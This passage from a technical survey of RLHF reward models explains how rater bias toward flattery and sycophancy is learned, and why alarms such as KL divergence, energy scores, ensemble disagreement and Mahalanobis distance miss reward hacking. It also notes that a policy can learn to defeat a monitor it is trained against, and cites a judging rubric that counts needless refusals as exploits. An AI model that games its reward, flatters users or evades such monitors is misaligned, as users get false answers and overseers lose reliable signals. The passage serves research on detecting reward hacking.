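Hiring more raters would not remove this advantage, even if they worked independently. In practice they may share an employer, a schedule and a stream of distressing material, which makes their judgments correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The average shift is still three percentage points, but the correlation makes it harder to measure precisely. Raters who share a bias also tend to agree, so their labels may pass a quality check based on agreement.

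All of this is a hypothesis. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who review violent or abusive material, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. The percentages and correlations are illustrative. But the arithmetic does not depend on the cause of the bias, so it applies equally to a persistent bias in labels from a language model.

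Shapira and colleagues give a more general condition for absorption. Suppose the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data. The reward model then scores agreeing with a user's false belief higher on average than correcting it if and only if the raters' average log-odds favour agreement.

Agreement can get a lower average score even when raters favour it in most comparisons, because a few very clear judgments for correction can outweigh a widespread but mild bias towards agreement. Suppose the agreeing response has a 60% chance of winning in nine out of ten kinds of comparison, but only a 1% chance in the tenth, where the correction is outstanding. The average log-odds are then about −0.09, so agreement scores slightly lower on average.

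A reward model can learn the raters' bias even if its predictions are imperfect. Suppose the raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.5, all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average. Another of Shapira and colleagues' results implies that the reward model still favours agreement by at least 0.28 points on average.

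Validation on held-out labels can even lead a developer to choose the biased model. In the flattery example, a reward model that ranked the two responses correctly would match 43% of the raters' choices, while one that ranked them the wrong way round would match 57%.

More detailed labels do not remove systematic error. Afsharrad and colleagues train reward models on graded judgments such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and predict about 85% of held-out judgments to within one grade. Graded labels contain more information about what raters think, but if raters overrate flattery, the labels will also reflect how much they overrate it.

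### Yudkowsky's argument and a reply

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Point 20 starts from the premise that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their answers must therefore predict their errors too, so a system that learns human feedback perfectly has learned an inaccurate description of what people want. Yudkowsky argues that a system that perfectly maximized the resulting rewards would kill the people who gave them.

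The word "compactly" matters because a reward model can learn a simple rule that applies to many pairs. A random flip in one pair doesn't help it predict the next, but a rule such as "flattery is worth half a point" improves its predictions on thousands of pairs, so training encourages the model to learn it. Yudkowsky adds in his next point that false beliefs are corrected when observations contradict their predictions, but nothing similar corrects a mistaken goal. A reward model's only observations are the raters' choices, and these support the bias.

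The argument is convincing up to this point, but predicting catastrophe also requires assuming that the system can find disastrous actions that people rate highly, and that nothing else will stop it from taking them. A chatbot that flatters its users fits the earlier part of the argument but is far from meeting these further assumptions.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects team members' comments on the list. One mostly agreed with point 20 but called it misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model it oversees. The overseer would still make systematic errors, but the model could not easily exploit them. Another accepted the claim about raters but was unsure whether developers could build in enough self-correction where human feedback matters most.

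A label error that follows a simple rule is also easier to correct once someone has identified it. Shapira and colleagues show how to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a user's false belief, with the penalty just large enough to stop optimization from making such responses more common. This requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. It also requires someone to recognize agreement as a bias, which the labels alone do not show.

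Wu's results suggest that self-correction is difficult. Fifty people compared chatbot answers and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and presented it as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the time. Language models were not dependable substitutes. When Wu pressed 13 of them to abandon a choice they had just made, the median model gave in about 91% of the time. These models were from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o-mini, and newer ones may give in less often. Still, the DeepMind reply depends on an overseer whose errors are hard to exploit, and a tendency to give in to pressure is very easy to exploit.

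### Separating the two errors

The split used above to bound a reward model's average error also holds for a single pair of responses, with each part keeping its sign:

$$\hat r - r^* \;=\; \underbrace{(\hat r - \tilde r)}_{\text{learning error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\tilde r - r^*)}_{\text{label error}}.$$

Each symbol here stands for the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. In the flattery example, the flattering response is 0.2 points worse under $r^*$ and 0.3 points better under $\tilde r$. If the reward model scores it 0.35 points higher than the other response, the learning error is 0.05 and the label error is 0.5.

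Covariate shift can increase the learning error, but it doesn't change the label error on a given pair, which depends on how raters judge that pair and not on how often it occurs. Random noise adds to label error by narrowing the gaps in $\tilde r$ without changing their order, while systematic error can reverse the order.

Label error and learning error can also cancel, so reducing learning error is an improvement only if the labels are sound. In this example, a reward model too crude to detect flattery would have a learning error of −0.5. This would exactly offset the label error, and the model would rank the responses correctly. A larger model or more data would remove the learning error and leave the reward model further from the target.

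A bias in the reward model does not prove that the raters were biased. When Wu swapped half the labels at random, the labels no longer favoured either response, but the trained reward model's scores still correlated with answer length at 0.39, a preference that came entirely from learning error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found a similar mismatch for a group of superficial features, which had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with human preferences.

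Combining the two kinds of error with how often inputs occur in the training data gives four cases:

| | Sound labels | Biased labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Common inputs** | The reward model usually matches both the raters and the target. | **The case at issue.** The reward model matches the raters and reproduces their bias, as with the confident wrong answers. |
| **Rare inputs** | The raters would judge correctly, but the reward model may not have learned how, as with the long answers in the length example. | The reward model may misjudge what the raters would choose, and the raters would choose wrongly anyway. The errors may add up or cancel. |

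Collecting more labels from the same raters makes rare inputs common in the training data. If the labels are biased, the reward model only learns the wrong preference more accurately on those inputs.

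## Prompts, responses or pairs: what "in-distribution" refers to

The last table sorts inputs into common and rare ones. A reward model's input consists of a prompt and a response, and each can be common even when the pair is rare. For example, chatbots often write "You're right", and people often ask about antibiotics, but "You're right" may be a rare reply to someone who thinks antibiotics cure colds. Calling an input "in-distribution" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whether the term refers to the prompt, the response or the pair, and which sample it is compared with.

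### Five reference distributions

A monitor could compare new inputs with earlier ones in at least five ways. In the table, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a response, and the last column gives a change that does not affect that row's distribution.

| Reference distribution | Notation | A change that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | $P(x)$ | The policy answers the same questions in a new way. |
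| Responses alone | $P(y)$ | "You're right" moves from correct statements to mistaken ones. |
| Responses given the prompt | $P(y\mid x)$ | Users start asking about a new subject. |
| Prompts and responses jointly | $P(x,y)$ | Raters stop comparing long answers with short ones. |
| Pairs that raters compared | $P(x,y_1,y_2)$ | Raters see the same pairs but choose differently. |

If the joint distribution stays the same, so do the three above it. For the KL divergence, the relation is an exact sum. With $P$ as the reference distribution and $P'$ as the new one,

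$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P'(x,y)\,\|\,P(x,y)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P'(x)\,\|\,P(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P'(y\mid x)\,\|\,P(y\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term on the right measures the change in prompts, and the second measures the average change in the responses to each prompt. The divergence of responses alone can be anything from zero to the total on the left, because ignoring the prompt can only discard information.

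During reinforcement learning, the prompt term is usually zero because the prompts come from a fixed distribution and only the policy changes. For their chatbot task, Eisenstein and colleagues split one preference dataset in half and trained reward models on one half and the policy on the other, so both sets of prompts came from the same source. All of the divergence is then in the second term, which the KL penalty limits. An alarm that monitors only prompts would give the same reading at the first training step and the last, whatever the policy had learned to write.

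The distribution of prompts does change in other circumstances. Developers sometimes switch to a new set of prompts between stages of training, and users write their own after release. In a long conversation, the prompt also includes the policy's earlier replies, so a change in the responses also changes later prompts.

### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

The distributions of prompts and responses can each stay the same while their joint distribution shifts. Suppose half of all prompts state a fact and half state a mistaken opinion, and the policy answers either "You're right" or "Not quite". The reference policy agrees with 80% of the facts and 20% of the mistaken opinions, while the optimized policy agrees with 50% of each.

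| Share of all exchanges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a fact | 40% | 25% |
| Disputes a fact | 10% | 25% |
| Agrees with a mistaken opinion | 10% | 25% |
| Disputes a mistaken opinion | 40% | 25% |

The prompts are still half facts and half opinions, and the policy still writes "You're right" half the time. Separate alarms for prompts and responses would detect no change, although agreement with mistaken opinions has gone from 10% to 25% of all exchanges. The joint divergence is about 0.22 nats. Optimizing with $\beta = 0.5$ produces exactly this shift if the reward model scores agreement 0.69 points higher when the user is mistaken and 0.69 points lower when the user is right. Raters might produce such scores if they liked having their opinions endorsed and plain facts qualified.

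An exact cancellation like this would be a coincidence, but a partial one is more likely and would still reduce the change measured by a monitor that ignores the prompt.

Reward models can ignore the prompt too. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between the scores that QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, gave to the two responses in pairs from its training data. They then replaced each prompt with others sampled at random, and the gaps stayed centred near their original values. Some gap should remain when one answer is fluent and the other garbled, whatever the question. But two answers about cooking pasta are about equally useless to someone asking about tax, so most gaps should have shrunk.

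Mao and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Nearly every pair contains two responses that appear nowhere else, so a network can lower its loss by learning which responses look better, without learning what each prompt asked for. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty in separating preferences that depend on the prompt from artifacts such as length and format. In the agreement example, a reward model that judged only the response would give "You're right" the same score whether it followed a fact or a mistake.

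*RMGAP* (2026) tests newer reward models on this point. It starts with four responses in different styles and uses a language model to write a prompt that suits each one. For the term "armed robbery", a terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a chatty one suits a request for a safety talk to teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases. The four responses stay the same throughout, so a reward model has to use the prompt to tell which one is best. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0 out of 100, against 64.7 for the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The newer model does better, but familiar responses evidently still lead to errors when the prompt changes which one is right.

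A comparison may be unfamiliar even when the prompt and each response are familiar. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of long and short answers to every prompt, but raters compared long answers only with long ones and short only with short. Adding ten points to the score of every long answer would not change the score difference within any pair, so it would not change the loss. The labels therefore contain no information about whether a long answer beats a short one. When best-of-$n$ chooses between the two, its choice depends on how the network happened to generalize. Real datasets are rarely split this completely, but a monitor that checks one response at a time cannot detect whether raters ever compared that response with the alternatives.

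### Support and density

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with a probability above zero. Density is how likely each of those inputs is, and for text, which is discrete, it is the same as probability. People often call a response "outside the support" when they mean only that it is very unlikely.

The literal claim is almost never true, because language models give every string of text some positive probability. They compute probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each raw output and divides by the total, and an exponential is never zero. Some sampling methods do set probabilities to zero by discarding the least likely tokens.

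Low density also has to be judged against a baseline, because any particular long response is very improbable. If a model gives each token in a 200-token response a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-60}$, even though nothing about it is unusual.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) base their method on whether a response is supported by the distribution of responses used to train the reward model. A token is "supported" if that distribution gives it a probability above zero of coming next at that point in the response. A response is unsupported if it contains any unsupported token. They collected responses that policies wrote during reinforcement learning, paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt, and compared the reward model's ranking of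 each pair with a gold model's. The two models agreed 75.91% of the time when the policy's response was supported and 58.10% when it was unsupported, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The share of unsupported responses grew as reinforcement learning continued.

They give unsupported tokens the lowest possible value during training and leave the values of supported tokens unchanged. This keeps the policy to responses that the reward model can score about as accurately as its test data. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model defines the right answer, so the 18-point difference reflects learning error. Confident wrong answers would count as supported if raters had often seen them.

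In practice, the method still depends on density. Dai and colleagues estimate next-token probabilities with a language model, whose softmax outputs are never zero, so the method has to treat probabilities below some small cut-off as zero. The choice of cut-off matters more for long responses. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of falling below the cut-off, about 10% of 100-token responses and 63% of 1,000-token responses would count as unsupported.

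### The labelled data or the reference policy

The reference policy often did not write the responses that raters judged, although the earlier examples assumed it did. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the KL penalty does not address distribution shift when the labelled responses came from another source, which they describe as the general case. In their chatbot task, a model with 52 billion parameters wrote the labelled responses, while the policy began as a different model, PaLM-2-XXS. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) likewise assumes in its theory that the labelled responses come from an unknown distribution, $\pi_{\text{data}}$, distinct from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

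This creates two possible reference samples, and a response can be typical of either one but unusual in the other. A small reference policy may make a kind of arithmetic error that the larger models behind the labelled data never made. The error is normal for the reference policy, but the reward model was never trained on one like it. Conversely, optimization may lead the policy to write careful answers that are unusual for the reference policy but common in the labelled data.

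Fine-tuning can widen the difference between a policy's responses and those used to train the reward model. Before reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained their chatbot policy on the responses that raters had preferred. This probably made the kinds of answer that raters rejected rarer in its output, but rejected answers make up half of the reward model's training data.

The labelled responses are the right reference for judging whether the reward model has relevant training data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) describes over-optimization as drift away from the region that human-labelled data cover. Dai and colleagues also use the labelled data, and object that a KL penalty restricts the policy too much where the reward model is reliable and doesn't account for where it is unreliable. A comparison with the reference policy's outputs instead shows whether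 optimization has changed the policy. Miao and colleagues' alarm uses these outputs. They are easier to get than labelled data, because anyone with the model can generate more, while developers often keep preference data private.

The choice also matters in another result from Eisenstein and colleagues, who used their reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from the reference policy. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate, but two models pretrained with different random seeds picked different responses more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may be near-ties, since 16 candidates often include several good ones. But every candidate came from the reference policy, so an alarm that treated that policy's ordinary outputs as safe would probably have fired rarely.

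### An early test with translated summaries

LeVine and colleagues measured the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses separately. They tested a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project, on human comparisons between summaries. Each prompt was a text to summarize, and the responses were two summaries of it. They treated English as in-distribution and created a shift by machine-translating the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German.

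They measured calibration as well as accuracy. The reward model's confidence in a comparison is the Bradley–Terry probability it assigns to the response it prefers. A well-calibrated model should be right in about 80% of the comparisons where its confidence is 80%. To calculate the calibration error, they grouped comparisons into ten bands of confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more comparisons.

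They also tested an alarm that uses the energy score, which is computed from the reward model's scores for the two responses. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that the alarm ranks a random shifted example as more unusual than a random English one, so 50% is chance. By the usual convention, the last column shows the share of shifted examples that pass as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of English ones.

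| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Shifted examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% | 60.2% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, more than three times as much as translating the prompts. Results were similar across the three languages, with accuracy on translated responses ranging from 65.2% for German to 66.4% for Spanish. Calibration got worse with translated responses but slightly better with translated prompts. The alarm performed poorly throughout, missing 60% of the examples even when both prompts and responses were translated.

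LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random to vary the size of the shift. At a rate of 25%, one prompt included the phrase "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". As more words changed, accuracy fell and the shift became easier to detect. Changes to responses again mattered more than changes to prompts. Translation had effects similar to changing about 15% of the words. LeVine and colleagues suspect that the translations were less unfamiliar to the reward model because its original training covered many languages.

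When responses contained a few random words, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, making it overconfident. When they contained many, its confidence fell too, and it was better calibrated than on ordinary English. A policy that drifts gradually away from the labelled data would first produce responses on which the reward model is overconfident, so low confidence may be a poor early warning.

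Neither kind of shift looks much like the result of optimization, which tends to produce fluent, high-scoring text in the same language. LeVine and colleagues say that random word changes do not represent any real-world shift, and warn that the original preference may no longer hold when the changes are heavy. If a random word ruins the better summary, the correct label has changed, and the test no longer measures covariate shift alone. Bad translation could have the same effect. Paraphrases that preserve the meaning avoid much of this problem, and Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models includes a benchmark that uses them, reWordBench. LeVine and colleagues' results also come from a single reward model on a single task.

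The small effect of prompts could mean that the reward model copes well with unfamiliar prompts or that it barely uses them. LeVine and colleagues found that accuracy fell less than they expected even when the prompts were completely random. A summary's quality depends on the text it summarizes, so a reward model that still ranks summaries well without that text must be judging mainly by the summaries themselves. In this test, such neglect of the prompt can be mistaken for robustness. Mao and colleagues found the same weakness in a newer model.

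### Later tests of prompt shift and response shift

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) used more natural shifts. They compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that direct preference optimization produces, where a response's score depends on how much more likely the trained policy is to write it than the reference policy. They trained both kinds on one of three datasets, then tested them on that dataset and five others. On the other datasets, the ordinary reward models lost between 3.4 and 14.2 percentage points of accuracy, about 10 on average, while the implicit ones lost about 13.

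These drops mix several causes, because the datasets differ in their prompts, responses and raters. People labelled some datasets and GPT-4 labelled others. A reward model trained on GPT-4's choices may score badly on human ones because the prompts are unlike those in its training data, or because GPT-4 and the human raters would choose differently on the same pair. The second possibility is a difference in $\tilde r$, which no measure of how unusual the inputs are would reveal.

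Lin and colleagues controlled for this in their other experiments. To shift the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same group of people. To shift the responses, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, and generated new responses with two versions of Llama 3, one of which had gone through preference optimization. GPT-4 labelled the new responses by the original procedure. Ordinary reward models beat implicit ones under both shifts.

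The prompt test also changes the responses, because a summary of a news article differs from a summary of a Reddit post. Translating only the prompt or only the response avoids this, but it creates pairs the reward model may never have encountered, such as a French post with an English summary. With ordinary text, it is hard to change one part of the input without changing the other part or how the two fit together.

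The losses carried over to training. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2B, in rounds, using new prompts and the model's latest responses. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 5.9% to 13.9% when an ordinary reward model chose the training pairs, but only to 11.1% when an implicit one did.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, tested all four combinations of old and new prompts and responses. Their training data came from UltraFeedback, which contains responses from 17 language models, and the new responses came from four others. A gold reward model supplied every label, so the standard for the correct preference stayed the same. They measured agreement with the gold model by Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0.6 when they agree on 80% of pairs, and 0 when they are unrelated.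 In their charts, $\tau$ lies between about 0.55 and 0.73 for new prompts, and between about 0.45 and 0.63 for responses from new models. Unfamiliar responses again appear to do more harm than unfamiliar prompts, this time with fluent text.

Hong and colleagues call the new responses "disjoint" from the old ones and define each model's response space as its support, the set of responses it could produce. By that definition the spaces are identical, because any of the models could produce any response. The new responses come from a different list of models, which changes only how likely each response is. A new model may write much like one of the original 17, so a "response-disjoint" test can include many answers similar to the old ones.

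*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) takes a large pool of prompts, with responses from many language models, and selects the cases on which two reward models disagree most, without deciding in advance what counts as unfamiliar. The resulting rankings of leading reward models differ noticeably from those on earlier benchmarks, so a high score on a fixed test set may not carry over to other prompts and responses. But disagreement can reveal an error only if the two models do not share it. Reward models trained on the same biased labels would tend to score flattery highly, so the search would miss the pairs that show they are wrong.

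## How density alarms work and what they detect

Developers commonly use four measures of how far new responses are from the reference distribution they have chosen. One of them, disagreement among reward models, strictly speaking measures uncertainty rather than density, but developers often use it for the same purpose.

| Monitor | Input | Basis of comparison | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
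| KL divergence | Token probabilities | The reference policy | A batch of responses |
| Energy score | The reward model's scores | A threshold set on ordinary examples | One pair of responses |
| Ensemble disagreement | Scores from several reward models | The other reward models | One response |
| Mahalanobis distance | The reward model's internal representation | The reference policy's responses | One response, or the share flagged in a batch |

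### KL divergence from the reference policy

To estimate the KL divergence, a program samples responses from the current policy, adds up the log-probability ratios of the tokens in each response, and averages the totals over the sample. If every token in a 100-token response is 5% more probable under the policy, that response contributes about 4.9 nats. The calculation takes little extra compute, because the KL penalty already requires these probabilities.

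The log-probability ratio between the current policy and the reference policy is a poor alarm for a single response. It tends to grow with length, and it is negative whenever the response is less probable under the current policy than under the reference policy. Only its average over responses sampled from the current policy, which is the KL divergence, has a clear meaning, so KL divergence works as an alarm for batches.

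Averaging can hide a rare exploit. Suppose the policy uses an exploit in 1% of its responses, and the reference policy would have used it in one response in a million. If nothing else changes, the exploit adds only about 0.08 nats to the KL divergence, compared with about 1.8 nats for ordinary best-of-16 sampling.

KL divergence also doesn't measure whether a change is good or bad. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism in a survey of detection methods, and adds that a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with very little increase in KL divergence. In the example of the confident wrong answers, optimization raised their share from 40% to 83%, a divergence of about 0.4 nats. A policy that instead raised the share of hedged correct answers from 60% to 97% would also diverge by about 0.4 nats, so an alarm set at 0.3 nats would stop both.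 Eisenstein and colleagues point out that developers want the policy to move away from its starting point when they can be confident of an improvement.

### The energy score and rising rewards

LeVine and colleagues borrowed the energy score from image and text classification. A classifier computes one raw score for each category, and training raises a category's score for inputs that resemble its examples. If every score is low, the input resembles none of the training categories. The energy score combines the raw scores into one number, which is high when all of them are low. For reward models, LeVine and colleagues replaced the category scores with the rewards of two responses:

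$$S = -\log\big(e^{\hat r(x,y_1)} + e^{\hat r(x,y_2)}\big).$$

Rewards of 2 and 1 give an energy of about −2.3, while rewards of −2 and −3 give about +1.7. The alarm fires when $S$ exceeds a threshold chosen from ordinary pairs. LeVine and colleagues preferred this method because it needs only the reward model's outputs. Outsiders often cannot see a reward model's internal representations or training data.

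The analogy with classification is weak, however, because a reward measures predicted preference, not resemblance to the training data. The reward model was trained on many rejected answers to score them low, but the energy score marks answers with low rewards as novel.

Optimization makes this much worse because it is designed to raise $\hat r$, and raising both rewards by one point lowers $S$ by exactly one point. The more the policy raises $\hat r$, the less likely the alarm is to go off.

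In the earlier length example, the reward model scored short, medium and long answers 1.5, 3 and 4.5, although long answers made up only 2% of the reference policy's output. A pair of short answers has an energy of −2.2, a pair of medium answers −3.7, and a pair of long answers −5.2. The alarm therefore ranks the rarest answers as the most familiar. If the energy were computed for one response at a time, it would be $-\hat r$, so best-of-$n$ would always select the candidate that looked least novel. The average energy would keep falling as optimization continued, even as the average true score collapsed.

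LeVine and colleagues did not test the alarm on output from a policy optimized against the reward model, so their tests could not reveal this problem. Even without such output, the alarm missed most of the translated examples.

One possible fix is to flag unusually high rewards too, but good answers also earn them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits that all scored above 0.85. The genuine responses averaged 0.91 and the exploits 0.89. The selection rule guaranteed similar averages, but the comparison shows that a developer cannot distinguish exploits from genuine responses by a high score alone.

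The energy score has another defect. It depends on the arbitrary constant that the training loss leaves free for each prompt, so two reward models that make identical predictions can give different alarms. Eisenstein and colleagues remove most of this freedom by adding a small penalty to the loss:

$$\eta\,\big(\hat r(x,y_w) + \hat r(x,y_l)\big)^2.$$

This pushes the sum of the two rewards in each labelled pair towards zero. If the rewards are $a$ and $-a$, the energy becomes $-\log(e^a + e^{-a})$, which is highest when $a = 0$. On such pairs the alarm detects only that the reward model gives the two responses similar rewards, so two similarly good answers to a familiar question would set it off.

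### Disagreement among reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues introduced the penalty for use with a different monitor, an ensemble of reward models. Developers train several reward models on the same task and score each response with all of them. The scores should agree when the labels determine the answer, but they spread out when the labels don't, because each model generalizes differently.

Suppose five reward models score one response 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and another response −1, 0.5, 3, 3 and 4.5. Both average 2, but the standard deviations are 0.14 and 1.97. The second response would set off an alarm based on the spread. Developers can also use the spread to make the reward more conservative, for example by subtracting one standard deviation from the mean, which gives 1.86 for the first response and 0.03 for the second. The scores need a common zero point, or models that rank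 the responses identically could appear to disagree.

The members of an ensemble must also differ from one another. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles whose members had different random seeds in pretraining, the first stage in which a network learns from general text, with ensembles whose members differed only in the later training on preferences. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) instead trains three copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on bootstrap samples, drawn at random with replacement from the same data. It describes their disagreement as a proxy for out-of-distribution inputs.

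There is good evidence that disagreement between reward models, unlike the energy score, grows as the policy is optimized. Every 2,000 training steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries for each test prompt and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and was lower throughout for models with different pretraining seeds.

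Running several large reward models at every training step takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead trains a single model to predict several quantiles of the reward. The median is the response's score, and the gap between a low and a high quantile is its uncertainty.

Disagreement can fail to reveal errors even when the problem is pure covariate shift. Five copies of the reward model in the length example, each trained with unlimited data from the reference policy, would all learn the same slope and so agree perfectly on the responses they misjudge. The same happens when they all learn a mistake from the labels. Conversely, a small ensemble may disagree about a common kind of response if the labels for it are few or noisy.

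*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an early test by Gleave and Irving (2022), who trained bootstrap ensembles of reward models and used disagreement among the models to decide which comparisons to label next. This worked no better than choosing comparisons at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that their models were too alike because they all came from the same pretrained model, and the later results on pretraining seeds support that explanation.

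### Mahalanobis distance after an information bottleneck

The best evidence for density alarms comes from Miao and colleagues. Their monitor measures distance using the list of numbers that the reward model computes for a prompt and response before converting that list into a score.

Ordinary distance would be misleading here, because some directions vary much more than others among normal responses. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If $s$ is the new response's representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference policy's responses, the squared distance is

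$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu).$$

In a representation with two independent coordinates whose standard deviations are 3 and 0.5, a response three units from the mean along the first coordinate has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is ordinary. A response three units away along the second has a distance of 6. On one dataset, Miao and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with straight-line distance and cosine distance, which depends on the angle between representations. Only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated exploits from other responses.

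The representation comes from an unusual reward model with an information bottleneck, a layer designed to discard information that does not help predict raters' choices. For each response, the network outputs a mean $m_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$ for each of 128 or 256 coordinates. It samples each coordinate from the corresponding normal distribution, and a small network turns the sampled values into a reward.

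Training then balances two aims. The rewards should predict the raters' choices, but every coordinate that departs from a standard normal distribution adds a cost:

$$\beta_{\text{IB}} \cdot \tfrac12\big(m_j^2 + s_j^2 - 1 - \log s_j^2\big).$$

Here $\beta_{\text{IB}}$ sets the strength of the compression and is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is pure noise and adds nothing to the loss, while one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 records something precisely and adds about 0.38 when $\beta_{\text{IB}} = 0.1$, the value that worked best. That is large compared with the preference loss of 0.69 from random guessing, so the reward model should keep a detail only if it lowers the preference loss by more than it adds. The bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary ones on held-back labels of the kind used in training,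 and slightly more accurate on four other benchmarks.

### From distances to an alarm

The monitor flags a response if its distance is so large that a distance that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Miao and colleagues call the share of flagged responses the Mahalanobis outlier proportion.

The 1% test relies on the standard result that $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom if the reference representations follow a normal distribution in $k$ dimensions. In two dimensions the 1% cut-off is $D^2 = 9.2$, or a distance of about 3, so the response at distance 6 would be flagged. The alarm should also flag about 10 of every 1,000 responses from an unchanged policy.

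The test is more sensitive to errors in the estimated spread when there are many dimensions. With 128 coordinates, a typical reference response has a $D^2$ of about 128, and the cut-off is about 168, so the cut-off distance $D$ is only 15% larger than the typical distance. If the estimated spread were 15% too small in every direction, the alarm would flag about half of all normal responses.

Miao and colleagues trim the reference sample to responses within a high-probability region so that it looks closer to a normal distribution. Trimming shrinks the estimated spread, and they also apply an extra mapping that makes exploits stand out more. The 1% is therefore a nominal false-alarm rate, not a guaranteed one. In their experiments the outlier proportion stayed low early in training, so trimming evidently did not ruin the alarm.

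They also give a theoretical reason for distance to matter. Suppose the reward is a linear function of the representation, with estimated weights $\hat\theta$. A limited number of labels leaves some doubt about the weights. If the representations are centred on zero, the lowest reward that any plausible weights would give a response is

$$\hat\theta^{\top}s - c\,\sqrt{s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}s},$$

where $c$ reflects the amount of doubt. The second term is $c$ times the Mahalanobis distance, so the reward model's score is least certain for distant responses.

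This derivation assumes that the labelled responses came from the reference policy, but in the experiments the labelled pairs came from Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference policy was trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The argument therefore applies only loosely to the paper's own alarm.

### Results on four language models and fifteen datasets

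Miao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning. They then took prompts from 15 datasets, covering general instructions, factual questions, safety and other subjects, and compared each model's responses before and after training. They used GPT-4 to identify which of the responses given after training were exploits.

They report that in all 60 combinations, the exploits lay far from the reference policy's responses, while the trained policy's other responses stayed close. Plots of Mahalanobis distance show the exploits as a separate group, but do not show what share of them the alarm would catch at a given rate of false alarms.

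With an ordinary reward model, the outlier proportion was low early in training and then rose sharply, and GPT-4's preference for the trained policy over the original one declined in the later stages. Miao and colleagues show these curves on all 15 datasets for Llama 2 and on three datasets for each of the other models.

With Llama 2, stopping training when the outlier proportion rose gave better results on two datasets than continuing with a KL penalty, though GPT-4 was still the judge. This is a stronger test than the plots because it measures whether acting on the alarm produces a better policy.

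Miao and colleagues also subtracted the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during training. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred Llama 2 trained with this penalty in 39% of comparisons and the version trained without it in 16%, and the rest were ties. On helpfulness prompts, where exploits were rarer, it preferred them in 28% and 24%. But once the policy is trained on the distance, a low outlier proportion is no longer independent evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the reward model, because the policy has learned to produce it. Wang and colleagues warn that any monitor used in this way comes under the same optimization pressure as the reward.

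### Which exploits GPT-4 counted

The results depend on what GPT-4 counted as an exploit. Its instructions listed three faults:

- The response severely repeats itself.
- It refuses to answer an ordinary question because of excessive caution.
- It strays far from the question.

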